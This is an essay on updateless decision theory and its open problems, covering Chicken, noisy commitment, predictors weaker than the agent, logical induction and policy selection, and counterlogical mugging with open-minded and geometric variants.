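Let f be the share of drivers who take Column's policy as given and respond to it, and suppose the rest go straight whatever Column does. If Column does the opposite of what it foresees, every driver goes straight and Column gets 1. If it always goes straight, it averages 4f, which is better when f is more than one quarter. That average is 3.6 if nine drivers in ten respond, but 0.4 if only one in ten does, in which case Column would do better to swerve for them all. Opponents produced by chance or by evolution, as one of Yudkowsky's critics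 suggested in discussing the Prisoner's Dilemma, may well belong to the group that doesn't respond.

### What UDT leaves open

Column's prior included the value of f, which Column treated as a fact about its opponents. But if Row also follows UDT, Row decides whether to respond to Column's policy, and makes that decision by considering whether Column responds to Row's policy.

In the terms of *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the world program for this game contains both drivers, so Row has to use its mathematical intuition to estimate what Column would do under each of Row's policies. If Row estimates that Column will respond to its policy, going straight is worth 4, so Row goes straight. If Row estimates that Column will go straight regardless, Row does best by swerving, which is worth 1. Row uses the formula to choose a policy given an estimate, but the formula doesn't determine the estimate.

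Column has the same problem. If each driver estimates that the other will respond, both go straight and get 0. Each has chosen the policy with the highest expected utility by its own estimate, so neither has misapplied UDT.

A defender of UDT could reply that the estimates were wrong, and that a good mathematical intuition wouldn't make such mistakes. Accurate estimates would rule out the crash, but they would still allow two outcomes. In one, Row goes straight because it correctly expects Column to respond, and Column swerves because it correctly expects Row to go straight regardless. In the other, both correctly expect Column to go straight regardless, so Row swerves. Accuracy alone doesn't favour either outcome, and the drivers strongly disagree about which is better.

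UDT 1.1 solved a similar problem for the two numbered copies by having both choose a single policy covering every input. The same method would work in Chicken if the drivers were exact copies whose shared prior made each equally likely to be the predictor or the predicted driver. They average 3 if both swerve and 2.5 if only one does, so the best shared policy is to swerve in either role. The method doesn't help drivers with different algorithms or priors, since no single calculation chooses for both.

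Dai recognized the gap at the time. He asked who would win if nobody moved logically first, and wrote that the agents would then still face an unsolved bargaining problem.

The clock might still help if the players treat it as a convention. In Battle of the Sexes, two people want to do the same thing but disagree about which thing. Hammond (2007), in *Beyond Normal Form Invariance*, notes that the way people play it in experiments seems to conflict with the idea that only the table of strategies and payoffs matters. For games in which one player moves earlier but the other doesn't see the move, he proposes a refined equilibrium based on a tacit understanding between them. A similar understanding could tell two drivers whose policy to hold fixed, but both their priors would already have to include it, because UDT doesn't supply it.

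### When the forecast is slightly unreliable

Even if both players agree about who moves first, the advantage of moving first may depend on how well the other player can observe the move. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) dropped the assumption that the follower sees the move perfectly and found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first mover's advantage.

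*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) uses a game similar to Bagwell's, with payoffs like those of two firms choosing how much to produce. The leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Follower produces little | Follower produces a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader produces a lot** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader produces little** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the firms choose simultaneously, the leader does better by producing little, whatever the follower does. The follower then produces a lot, and the leader gets 3.20. If the follower can see the leader's choice, the leader produces a lot, the follower responds by producing little, and the leader gets 4.80.

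Now suppose the follower sees a signal that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader is producing little, it treats any signal to the contrary as an error and keeps producing a lot. The leader knows the follower will ignore the signal, so it has no reason to produce more. This is the only equilibrium in which neither side randomizes, and it gives the leader the same 3.20 as the simultaneous game.

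Bagwell showed in general that when the follower always has a single best response, the game with noise has exactly the same equilibria without randomizing as the simultaneous game. Chicken has two of these. In one, the leader goes straight and the follower swerves whatever the signal, and in the other, the leader swerves and the follower always goes straight. The leader can therefore still get 4, but noise removes the argument that it must. That argument relies on a sensible follower swerving once it sees the leader go straight. When the observation is noisy, a follower who is certain that the leader will swerve can dismiss any evidence that it won't.

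Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomize. They showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium whose outcome, when the noise is small, is close to the outcome under perfect observation. They call this the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium, and it is the one players choose under their theory of equilibrium selection.

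In Huck and Müller's game, let ε be the probability that the signal is wrong. In this equilibrium, the leader produces a lot with probability 1 − ε. The follower always produces little if the signal indicates that the leader is producing a lot, and otherwise produces little with probability (1 − 4ε) ÷ (2 − 4ε). With 1 per cent noise, that probability is about 49 per cent, and the leader averages about 4.78, almost as much as with a perfect signal. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, similarly found that in games with more players, except for special combinations of payoffs, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise remains approximately available when the noise is small.

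Van Damme and Hurkens have the stronger argument, because the equilibrium Bagwell emphasizes requires the follower to be so certain the leader won't produce a lot that no evidence, however good, could change its mind. In the market game, a follower with a 99 per cent accurate signal should respond to it if it initially gave the leader more than a 1 per cent chance of producing a lot. A signal that the leader is producing a lot would raise an initial estimate of 2 per cent to 67 per cent.

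Huck and Müller tested the two predictions with 120 economics students in Berlin. The students played five rounds in the same role and never met the same opponent twice. To create the noise, they drew numbered chips from an urn, and the experimenters wrote the resulting signal on a sealed envelope that contained the leader's choice. The table shows how many of the 20 leaders in each group chose to produce a lot.

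| Chance of a wrong signal | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 15 | 14 |
| **1 per cent** | 13 | 19 |
| **10 per cent** | 7 | 14 |

With 10 per cent noise, most leaders gave up the advantage at first, as Bagwell would predict, but many changed their minds with experience. Huck and Müller suspect that the group without noise didn't improve because its members were bored. These results are good evidence that people can keep a first mover's advantage despite some noise. They are less informative about predictors, because the experiment's signal depended on a choice the leader had already made, whereas a forecast comes before the choice.

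A predictor may also need resources, such as computing time, to make its forecast. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, even a small cost of observing the leader can destroy the value of commitment in many standard games, although the value returns if the players are less than fully rational. A follower who already knows what the leader will do has no reason to incur that cost, and a leader whom nobody observes can't influence the follower. As with noise, randomizing can restore the advantage, because a follower who is unsure what the leader will do has a reason to look. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the follower in a contest choose how precise a signal to buy, and finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

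## A predictor weaker than the agent it predicts

A predictor can be much weaker than the agent it predicts. The driver couldn't simulate the hitchhiker's brain, but she could tell from his face whether he would pay. Gary Drescher, who devised the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, also described a version in which the predictor reasons far less than the agent. It is called "agent simulates predictor". *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* presents it as a case in which extra computing power seems to hurt the agent.

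The opaque box again holds $1,000,000 only if the predictor expects the agent to leave the other $1,000 behind. The predictor knows that the agent follows UDT and roughly how much computing power it has, and makes its forecast by general reasoning from those facts. The agent can run the predictor's entire calculation before choosing. It then goes wrong as follows:

1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns the forecast.
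2. The agent now gives that forecast a probability of 1, whichever boxes it considers taking.
3. Taking both boxes is therefore worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the forecast was, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor can follow steps 1 to 3 in outline, because it knows how the agent decides and that it can afford the simulation. It forecasts that the agent will take both and leaves the opaque box empty.

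The agent's simulation and the predictor's forecast were both accurate, and the agent gets $1,000. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that the agent in Newcomb's problem needs ample time to think after the predictor has set up the boxes, because earlier deliberation might causally influence the forecast. Drescher's agent uses that time to compute the forecast. It would be $999,000 richer if it had been too slow to do so and had treated the forecast as depending on its choice.

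### A version with proofs

Vladimir Slepnev formalized the problem in 2011, giving the agent more computing power than the predictor but weaker axioms. The agent uses Peano arithmetic and can search through proofs long enough to trace every step of the predictor's calculation. The predictor checks only short proofs but uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that Peano arithmetic is sound.

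The agent first looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000. If it finds one, it performs that act. Otherwise it repeats the search for $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0.

If the predictor has filled the opaque box, the agent can trace the predictor's calculation to prove that the million is there and that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, so it takes both. If the box is empty, the agent can prove that taking both yields $1,000. It can't first find a proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000, because it would then take one box and get nothing, and Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. So it takes both boxes here too. This argument has a short proof in ZFC, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

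The result changes if the agent and predictor swap axioms and search limits. The agent can no longer simulate the predictor, but it can prove that the prediction will be correct, so the opaque box is full exactly when the agent takes only that box. The agent finds a proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and no proof that another choice yields more, so it takes one box and gets the million. The same decision rule fails in the original setup, where the agent can simulate the predictor but has no proof that the prediction will be correct.

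A comment under *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* suggests that the agent that fails may be right to take both boxes, because its axioms don't tell it that the predictor's axioms are consistent. This is reasonable if the agent has no other reason to trust the predictor. But in Drescher's informal version, the agent could have seen the predictor forecast thousands of similar choices correctly. Even that record wouldn't help, because once the agent has computed this particular forecast, it no longer needs evidence about how accurate the predictor usually is.

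There is a limit to how weak a reliable predictor can be. An agent that can compute the forecast could do the opposite, and no predictor would be right about an agent that did. A weak predictor can be reliable only if the agent's decision follows from something simple enough for the predictor to work out. Both "always take one box" and "compute the forecast, then take whatever is worth more" are simple enough, but they lead to very different payoffs.

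### Why UDT 1.1 doesn't escape

UDT 1.1 gives the same answer as UDT 1.0 in this problem. Every agent receives the same input, so a policy is just a choice between one box and two. UDT 1.1 chooses its whole policy before looking at its input, but this doesn't keep it from learning the forecast, because it derives the forecast from the world program, which includes the predictor's code.

The trouble comes from M(f, E), the agent's estimate of how the world would run under policy f. If the agent's mathematical intuition has established that the predictor leaves the box empty, it assigns zero probability to every history in which the box is full, whatever f is. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000, and taking only that box is worth nothing.

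Transparent boxes show how odd this is. If a UDT agent sees the million in the box, it ignores that observation when it ranks policies, so it leaves the $1,000 behind. If it instead learns the same fact by proving that the million is there, it accounts for the proof and takes both boxes.

One could try to repair this by changing what the agent supposes when it considers an act. Yudkowsky and Soares want the agent to imagine that the forecast switches too when it imagines switching from one box to two. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call this a logical counterfactual and treat it as one of UDT's two main ideas, along with choosing a policy. They also report that there is no fully satisfactory way to formalize it. If an agent has already proved what the forecast is, then to suppose a different forecast it must suppose that a theorem is false, and in ordinary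 logic anything follows from a contradiction.

It is also unclear how much should change under such a supposition. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers the idea that an agent should treat an exact copy of itself as fully under its "logical control", and rougher models as much less so, but leaves open how this would work. Drescher's predictor has only a very rough model of the agent, yet its forecast depends entirely on how the agent decides.

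### Probabilities for unproved statements

Before it simulates the predictor, the agent doesn't know the forecast, although it could work it out from what it already knows. This is logical uncertainty, which, unlike uncertainty about a coin toss, can be removed by thought alone. Mathematicians often face it and, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction.

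Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner gives probability 1 to everything that follows from what it knows. *Embedded Agency* notes that such a reasoner, if it knew its own source code, should already know what it was going to do, and would then have trouble asking what would happen if it did something else. A UDT agent needs probabilities for its own acts before it has chosen them, which is why *Updateless Decision Theory* calls a theory of logical uncertainty essential to a full formalization.

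Logical induction is a procedure that produces such probabilities and improves them over time. It works like a market in mathematical statements. Simple programs act as traders, buying statements they estimate to be underpriced and selling those they estimate to be overpriced. The price of a statement serves as its probability. As a theorem prover establishes more results, traders that bet on them gain money and influence. The procedure sets prices so that no trader with limited computing time can exploit the market indefinitely. Pₙ denotes the prices after n stages of reasoning.

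Such a market can learn to forecast a long calculation without running it. If programs of a certain kind have always returned 1, traders who bet that the next will also return 1 make money, and the price rises. The market can similarly learn to trust stronger axioms. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) points out that both advantages in Slepnev's model, longer proofs and stronger axioms, therefore reduce to having more time to think.

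Logical induction doesn't solve Drescher's problem by itself, because an agent that runs the market long enough still learns the forecast and takes both boxes. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski's 2019 follow-up, describes thinking longer as a kind of updating, which UDT is supposed to avoid.

### Logical time

In September 2018, Demski introduced logical time, an informal way of talking about who depends on whose reasoning. Suppose a chess player considers moving her bishop, plays out the game in her head, finds that she loses after several moves, and leaves the bishop where it is. The imagined game comes before her actual move in logical time because the move depends on how that game went, even though it never took place on the board.

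Agents that make predictions try to be later in logical time than whatever they predict. When two agents try to predict each other, they compete to be later, which isn't always wise. Chicken already showed this, and *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* gives another example. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives that many dollars if the numbers add up to 10 or less. A human who knows only that a UDT opponent is a powerful predictor writes 9, and the opponent foresees this and writes 1.

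Demski suggested picturing logical time as the order in which a theorem prover reaches its results, with shorter proofs coming first. In Slepnev's model, this order forms a loop. The agent is later than the predictor because it can search longer proofs, but the predictor is also later than the agent because its stronger axioms give it a short proof of what the agent will do. The agent's weaker axioms keep it from recognizing the loop, so it treats the forecast as a fact from its past that it can't affect. Wei Dai's rule puts whoever can simulate the other second, so it has the predictor deciding first and leaves out the sense in which the predictor is later.

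A looser version of the loop remains with logical induction. If an agent settles into a reliable pattern of decisions, an inductor that has run for much less time can learn the pattern and forecast the agent's next decision. The forecast may be wrong, because the inductor hasn't run the agent's calculation and the agent's longer reasoning always adds a little information.

Demski also claimed that in logical time, all games are repeated games. An agent can forecast how a game will go by looking at similar games that are small enough to work through, including the same game between the same players when both have had less time to think. These games serve as earlier rounds, although none of them took place, and the agent can learn from them before it makes its only real choice.

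Suppose a predictor in Newcomb's problem expects the agent to repeat its choice from the previous round, and fills the opaque box in the first round. Over two rounds, an agent that always takes one box gets $2,000,000. An agent that always takes both gets $1,001,000 in the first round and $1,000 in the second, for a total of $1,002,000. If simpler versions of the problem count as earlier rounds, a weak predictor can learn from them that the agent takes both boxes, so an agent that wants the million has a reason to establish a pattern of taking one.

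The same reasoning would let players use tit for tat in a Prisoner's Dilemma they play only once. Each cooperates if the other cooperated in the simpler versions. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* interprets FairBot this way. A proof that the opponent cooperates corresponds to the opponent having cooperated in every earlier round, so FairBot resembles a player who cooperates until the other defects, then always defects.

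Unlike ordinary repetition, though, the imagined series has only one round that pays real money. A shopkeeper who deals honestly today expects to profit from it tomorrow, but an agent that cares only about the paying round can learn from all the others and still see no reason to keep up a good pattern. Demski acknowledged that agents built directly on logical induction behave this way and do worse as a result, even in the one decision they care about. They end up defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

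Repetition also makes it harder to say which outcome the players will reach, because nearly any pattern of play, including very bad ones, can be an equilibrium of a repeated game. And the players may disagree about which simpler games count as earlier rounds. Demski asked readers not to take the concept too seriously. It is more useful for explaining how a weak predictor can be right than for working out what the agent should do about it.

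### Deciding how long to think

Computing the forecast does no harm by itself, since an agent could know exactly what is in the box and still leave the $1,000 behind. An agent loses the million when it lets this knowledge affect its choice, so it needs a way to settle on a policy before it computes the forecast.

*“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* reprints messages in which Dai considers predictors with less computing power than the agent. In April 2010, he described one that simulates the agent for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and fills the opaque box only if the simulation chooses one box within that time. The agent has 10²⁰⁰ steps, but it gets the million only if it decides to take one box within the first 10¹⁰⁰. In a companion problem, Omega puts $1,000,000 in each of a million boxes except the one it expects the agent to choose. The agent does best to choose using a calculation that Omega can't finish or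 shortcut. In both problems, the payoff depends on how predictable the agent's reasoning is as well as on what it chooses.

UDT2, which Dai proposed in January 2011, makes thinking time part of the decision. The agent chooses which program to turn itself into and when to do so. At regular intervals, it interrupts its mathematical intuition and considers what would follow from becoming each possible program now. One option is to keep thinking and consider the question again later.

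He designed this for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the player with more computing power simulates the other, learns its move and defects. Under UDT2, the weaker player could turn itself into a program, K, that simulates both original players and cooperates only if both turn themselves into K within a time limit. If the stronger player works this out, it can also see that the weaker player will defect unless both become K, so the stronger player becomes K instead of defecting, and both cooperate.

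Dai thought UDT2 would solve Drescher's problem too, but he never specified it precisely and later said he wasn't very happy with it. One difficulty is that the agent has to use its current beliefs, which may be poor, to judge when to stop thinking. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* says that early beliefs would at least have to reflect how unreliable they are.

### Letting an early stage choose the policy

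Demski's policy selection fixes the stopping point in advance. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time, f(n), and uses its probabilities to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the conclusions of longer reasoning, Pₙ, and returns an act. The agent then runs the inductor for the full time, n, and applies the policy to the results. It therefore treats its later conclusions much as UDT 1.1 treats later observations.

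If m = f(n), the agent chooses the policy p that maximizes

Eₘ[U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p]

where Eₘ is an average weighted by the early probabilities and U(x) is the payoff in the problem numbered x. The formula has x in place of n because the early stage may be too short to have good beliefs about a number as large as n. It therefore chooses one policy for all the problems that share its stopping point. For example, if f(n) is the number of digits in n, the early stage makes the same choice for every problem from 100,000 to 999,999. The agent also occasionally tries a policy more or less at random, which gives it evidence about policies it wouldn't otherwise choose.

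Suppose the agent reasons for a million steps but chooses its policy after the first 100, and the predictor reasons for 10,000. After 100 steps, the agent can't yet compute the forecast, but it may have learned from simpler cases that forecasts tend to match policies, and so expect to do best by taking one box whatever it later proves. The predictor has time to repeat those 100 steps, identify the policy and work out that the agent will take one box, so it puts $1 million in the box. The agent later calculates that the money is there, but still takes only that box and leaves the other $1,000.

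The early stage need not be very ignorant for this to work. Let a be the probability it gives to the box being full if it takes one box, and b the probability if it takes both. Taking one box is better when a − b exceeds 0.001. Even if the early stage already suspects that the box is empty, with a = 0.03 and b = 0.01, taking one box is worth $30,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000.

The agent can also adjust its policy to the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever it predicts at least a 95 per cent chance that the agent will take only that box, the best policy is to take one box just over 95 per cent of the time, which earns almost $50 more on average than always taking one box. If the amount in the box is proportional to the predictor's confidence, each percentage point of confidence is worth $10,000 and costs the agent only $10, so the agent should always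 take one box.

This method relies on logical induction. *Predictable Exploration*, in which Demski first suggested the two stages, explains why a short proof search can't replace the early market. The agent would have to stop early enough for the predictor to prove what it will do, yet late enough to have verified that the predictor's proofs are sound. A bounded form of Löb's theorem makes it very unlikely that any proof length satisfies both conditions. An inductor can learn to trust the predictor from experience, without a proof, so it probably has a suitable interval.

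### Where the early stage stops

The solution depends on stopping within that interval. With a predictor that reasons for 10,000 steps, the possibilities look like this:

| Early stage stops after | What it has learned | Policy it chooses | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5 steps** | Almost nothing | Could be anything | Unpredictable |
| **100 steps** | Forecasts tend to match policies | One box | $1,000,000 |
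| **20,000 steps** | What the forecast is | Both boxes | $1,000 |

These step counts are illustrative. Demski's results concern what happens as n grows without limit, and they require f(n) to be small enough compared with the predictor's reasoning time. For any particular agent, logical induction guarantees almost nothing about its beliefs after a short time. A slower-growing f works for weaker predictors, but the agent takes longer to reach sensible policies. Demski offered no principle for choosing f and called the method "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight".

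Sometimes there may be no suitable stopping point. In another of Demski's cases, a creator builds an agent to plant flowers and runs it only if it would predictably plant them. The agent would rather not plant, but it prefers planting to never existing. The early stage would choose to plant if it didn't yet know whether the agent exists. But if the agent starts with axioms about itself, or with sense data, it can infer that it exists before it chooses any policy, and then it has no reason to plant.

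Demski used a case called Troll Bridge to argue that no choice of f helps as long as f keeps growing. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 5 for staying put, but if the agent crosses only as one of its random experiments, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. If the early stage could prove that crossing leads to 0, it would never choose to cross. Any crossing would then be an experiment, so crossing would in fact lead to 0. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to 0, so it stays put and gets 5.

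Demski hadn't checked this proof in detail. Paul Christiano doubted it and suggested considering a case where a trader with 90 per cent of the market's initial wealth wants to cross. Demski replied that if prices jump to 1 as soon as the theorem prover establishes a result, that trader would lose its money when the proof appeared, but he agreed that the argument needed a more thorough check.

Richard Ngo later asked whether an even earlier stage, f(f(n)), could decide how to use the stage at f(n). Martín Soto answered that extra layers give more protection against learning too much, but mean that the first decision is made with even less knowledge. An agent could avoid this trade-off if it already knew which facts to ignore, but he argued that this would require it to have thought about them at length or started with a lucky prior.

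## A coin toss decided by a digit of pi: how early should the policy be chosen?

An agent facing Drescher's predictor loses a million dollars by finishing a calculation. Counterfactual mugging poses a similar problem if Omega replaces the coin with a fact of arithmetic. Suppose Omega asks the agent for a large number, and she says "one trillion". Omega then explains that if the trillionth digit of pi is even, it will ask her for $100. If the digit is odd, it will pay her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid had the digit been even. She named the number before she knew what it was for, so Omega can't have picked a digit that favors it. It tells her, truthfully, that the digit is even. *Doubts about Updatelessness* calls this problem counterlogical mugging.

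Until someone computes the digit, odd and even look equally likely, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, as it was with the coin. A logically updateless agent ranks her policies without using the parity, even if she knows it or could work it out, so she pays.

### A branch that was never possible

Nesov's coin was deterministic, but "tails" still describes a consistent course of events, which slightly different starting conditions would have produced. If the trillionth digit of pi is even, no consistent course of events contains an odd one. Someone who pays over a coin can say that she cares about what happens if it lands the other way. With pi there is no such alternative to care about, so someone who pays is honouring the fact that she once didn't know what the digit was.

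The argument from averages changes too. If 1,000 people who would pay each face their own coin toss, about half of them get the $10,000. If they all face the same digit of pi and it is even, they lose $100,000 between them and nobody gets anything. The average gain of $4,950 returns only if Omega uses a different distant digit for each person, since about half of those digits should be odd. Some people then actually win, and paying looks like a sensible habit for anyone who will meet many such offers, though it is harder to defend for someone who will meet only one.

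### Too early and too late

If the agent should act on what she believed before she knew the digit, she has to decide how far back to go. Suppose she will get one offer from Omega about a distant digit and a hundred from a trickster. Each time, the trickster asks for $100 and promises that he would have paid her $10,000 for being willing to pay if some power of two, such as 2 to the power of 1,000, had been odd. He can promise this honestly because he will never have to pay.

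| When she chooses her policy | Omega's offer | Trickster's offers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before learning that powers of two are even** | Pays: $4,950 | Pays: −$10,000 | −$5,050 |
| **After learning that, before computing the digit** | Pays: $4,950 | Refuses: $0 | $4,950 |
| **After computing the digit** | Refuses: $0 | Refuses: $0 | $0 |

The figures for Omega are averages over the digits she might have named. At the earliest stage, each of the trickster's offers looks as good to her as Omega's, and for the same reason. At the latest stage, she knows that neither reward was ever possible. The middle stage gives the best results, but nothing in UDT requires her to stop there. Both rewards depend on false arithmetical claims, which differ only in how long it takes to discover that they are false.

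She could choose her policy very early and still avoid the trickster, for example by resolving to pay unless a short proof rules out the reward. But to see why that policy is good, she would already have to suspect that people who pick their own questions tend to know the answers, and she has to learn that too.

Choosing a policy early is harder here than with an ordinary coin because the agent gets better at mathematics over time. Garrabrant (2017), in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, points out that in the standard models an agent is as capable at the start as it will ever be. It can pick a policy it fully understands, and its later selves only have to follow that policy. With logical uncertainty, the early self can't write down a response to every theorem it might later prove. It has to pick a complicated program and hand control to a later self that is more powerful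 and that it doesn't understand. Garrabrant compares this to a human trying to get a powerful AI system to act on her behalf.

It is also hard to keep an agent ignorant of the right things. One idea was to use a universal inductor, roughly a logical inductor without a supply of theorems, in the hope that it would stay uncertain about distant digits of pi. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why this doesn't work. A short program can print the digits of pi, but a sequence that matches pi for a long time and then differs needs a longer description. An inductor that favours simple patterns will therefore predict the later digits from the earlier ones, even if it doesn't know the axioms of arithmetic. *Doubts about Updatelessness* reports that thinking about such inductors made full updatelessness look less achievable than the partial kind that policy selection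 provides.

### Soto's trade-off

Martín Soto, who worked on logical updatelessness with Demski, argued in February 2024 that the difficulty is fundamental. Knowing a fact helps an agent in many situations, including some she can't foresee. But once her actions depend on the digit, she no longer cooperates with the version of herself who would have found that the digit is odd. Soto sees the same trade-off for every mathematical fact, from the tenth digit of pi to Fermat's Last Theorem.

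Soto thinks she can't solve the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on everything she has learned, it depends on the parity, and she will refuse Omega. If it doesn't depend on the parity, she is being updateless about it.

The agent can be updateless about a fact in one situation and still use it in another. Soto acknowledges this with the example of a quiz host who asks for the digit's parity. Suppose the host pays $1,000 for a correct answer, and the agent is equally likely to meet him or Omega.

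| Policy | If she meets Omega | If she meets the host | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ignore the digit** | $4,950 | $500 | $2,725 |
| **Use the digit** | $0 | $1,000 | $500 |
| **Use it only for the host** | $4,950 | $1,000 | $2,975 |

The third policy loses nothing, and an agent who foresees both meetings can adopt it in advance. Soto worries about situations the agent hasn't foreseen. She then has to guess, before she has thought much about it, whether acting on a given kind of fact will help her or let others take advantage of her. Agents with different priors will guess differently, so Soto sees no rule that would settle the matter for every prior. He still allows for good rules of thumb, since an agent may notice that certain kinds of discovery are nearly always safe to act on.

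Soto compares a strongly updateless agent, which stakes everything on its prior, to a gambler who stakes everything whenever the odds are in her favour. This gives her the highest expected wealth, but she usually goes broke, while a gambler who stakes only a fraction each time survives. He adds that agents who always update may also lose most of their resources to others who exploit them, so he leaves open which kind would last longer.

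Yudkowsky objected to describing an updateless agent as afraid to learn. In his view, she can learn whatever she likes and then act as her past self would have wanted, so information can't hurt her unless somebody punishes her just for having it. Soto agreed and called his own talk of fear a caricature. His concern was whether an act should depend on the information, which the agent's prior has to settle in advance. Yudkowsky is right about what updatelessness means, but that doesn't protect the agent from a bad prior. For example, an agent who knows that powers of two are even, but acts as her most ignorant self would have wanted, still hands the trickster $10,000.

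Another reader proposed a simple rule under which the agent chooses her policy using the results of all her calculations but none of her observations. She would then pay when the mugging depends on a coin toss, refuse when it depends on a digit of pi, and never have a reason to avoid thinking. The reader accepted that she would lose out in counterlogical muggings, but expected these to be rare.

Soto, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, doubted that there is a sharp line between calculation and observation. The reader replied that if we specify an agent's prior and the channel through which it observes the world, it is clear enough which calculations it performs internally. That seems a good answer for an agent that somebody has designed. Soto's stronger objection was that other agents might not respect the boundary, and could gain by committing before they had done the calculations. Acting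 on every calculation also hurts an agent outside exotic offers about pi, since it loses the million in Drescher's problem.

Sylvester Kollin questioned the standard Soto had used to judge ordinary decision theories unstable. An agent who uses sophisticated choice expects her later refusal and plans around it, so she is consistent over time without paying Omega. Soto explained that he called a theory stable if its followers have no use for commitments. Kollin then asked why wanting a commitment device should count against a theory. Causal theorists ask the same about the hitchhiker case, and the digit-of-pi case gives them no new reason to change their minds.

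One commenter suggested that updatelessness wasn't to blame, and that people want something from decision theory that it can provide only when a single agent faces a simple problem. Soto largely agreed, but thought practical measures might still greatly reduce the difficulty.

### Possibilities the agent never thought of

A prior can also leave out a relevant possibility entirely, rather than give it a low probability, because the agent has never thought of it. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) consider this case in *Open-minded updatelessness*. In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who moves first but foresees her whole policy and responds to it. She gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor goes straight, and −10 if they crash.

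Against a normal predictor, Alice should go straight whatever she sees, because the predictor will foresee this and swerve. But there may be crazy predictors, who go straight regardless of her policy. If p is the prior probability that she faces a crazy predictor, always going straight has an expected payoff of −10p. Swerving whenever the predictor goes straight has a payoff of −1, since a normal predictor will foresee this policy and go straight too. Swerving is therefore better when p is above one in ten.

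Now suppose it has never occurred to Alice that a predictor might be crazy. She adopts the policy of going straight, and then sees the predictor go straight, which she had thought impossible. She then thinks of crazy predictors for the first time. If she is closed-mindedly updateless, she ignores the new idea and crashes. If she is open-mindedly updateless, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start, and follows the policy that looks best under this revised prior. If she decides she should have thought the two kinds of predictor equally likely, going straight is worth −5, so she swerves.

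She still isn't updating in the usual sense, because she doesn't treat what the predictor just did as evidence that it is crazy. Suppose she decides the right starting probability was 5 per cent. Going straight is then worth −0.5 by her revised prior, which is better than −1. So she goes straight into a predictor that is certainly crazy, since a normal one would have foreseen her policy and swerved.

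An open-minded agent also gives others a new way to exploit her. If Alice would swerve once she had thought of crazy predictors, a normal predictor can go straight on purpose to give her the idea. She then gets −1 against an opponent who would have swerved for a closed-minded driver. To prevent this, Macé and colleagues define a second version of their theory, in which the agent keeps her old policy whenever revising it would make her exploitable. But if both kinds of predictor are equally likely, the old policy has an expected payoff of −5 and the revised one −1. They show that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that is best under her revised prior, and they prefer the version that allows exploitation. The higher payoff supports that preference here, provided that Alice trusts her revised prior.

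They leave open how she should choose it. A popular rule called reverse Bayesianism keeps the ratios between the old possibilities' probabilities the same when a new possibility appears. Alice had only one old possibility, so the rule doesn't help her choose p. Critics add that discovering a new possibility may be evidence about the old ones.

Macé and colleagues suggest that Alice might prefer to fix her policy for good rather than stay open-minded if revising it took too much computing, if she expected to acquire beliefs or preferences that she now rejects, or if others found a fixed policy easier to predict. Soto therefore sees open-mindedness as a choice among partial commitments that doesn't remove the trade-off.

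Macé and colleagues also set logical uncertainty aside. The agent in counterlogical mugging has thought of both parities and lacks only the calculation, so their theory doesn't settle whether she should pay. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) gives a reason to let the prior change in such cases too. If Omega returns every week and demands $100 based on the same digit, an agent who follows UDT pays every time, because the weight she gives to the other parity never falls. She loses $5,200 a year. If Omega used a new digit each week, the same policy would earn her about $257,400 a year. Her prior gives both series of offers the same expected value, although she has already learned that she will never win when the digit stays the same.

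*Geometric UDT*, which Demski published in November 2025, turns this into a concrete proposal. The agent divides her prior into hypotheses and treats them like parties to a negotiation. Each hypothesis's fallback is what she would get by updating in the ordinary way if that hypothesis were true. She then chooses the policy with the highest product of gains over these fallbacks.

For the digit of pi, the two hypotheses are "even" and "odd". An updating agent refuses to pay Omega, so the fallback is $0 under both. Paying would gain $10,000 under "odd" but lose $100 under "even". Because paying doesn't gain under both hypotheses, she refuses, and she keeps refusing every week. In the symmetric version, Omega asks for $100 whatever the parity. Paying in both cases then gains $9,900 under each hypothesis, so she pays. She would also pay over a coin that was fair under both hypotheses, because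 the expected gain would be $4,950 under each.

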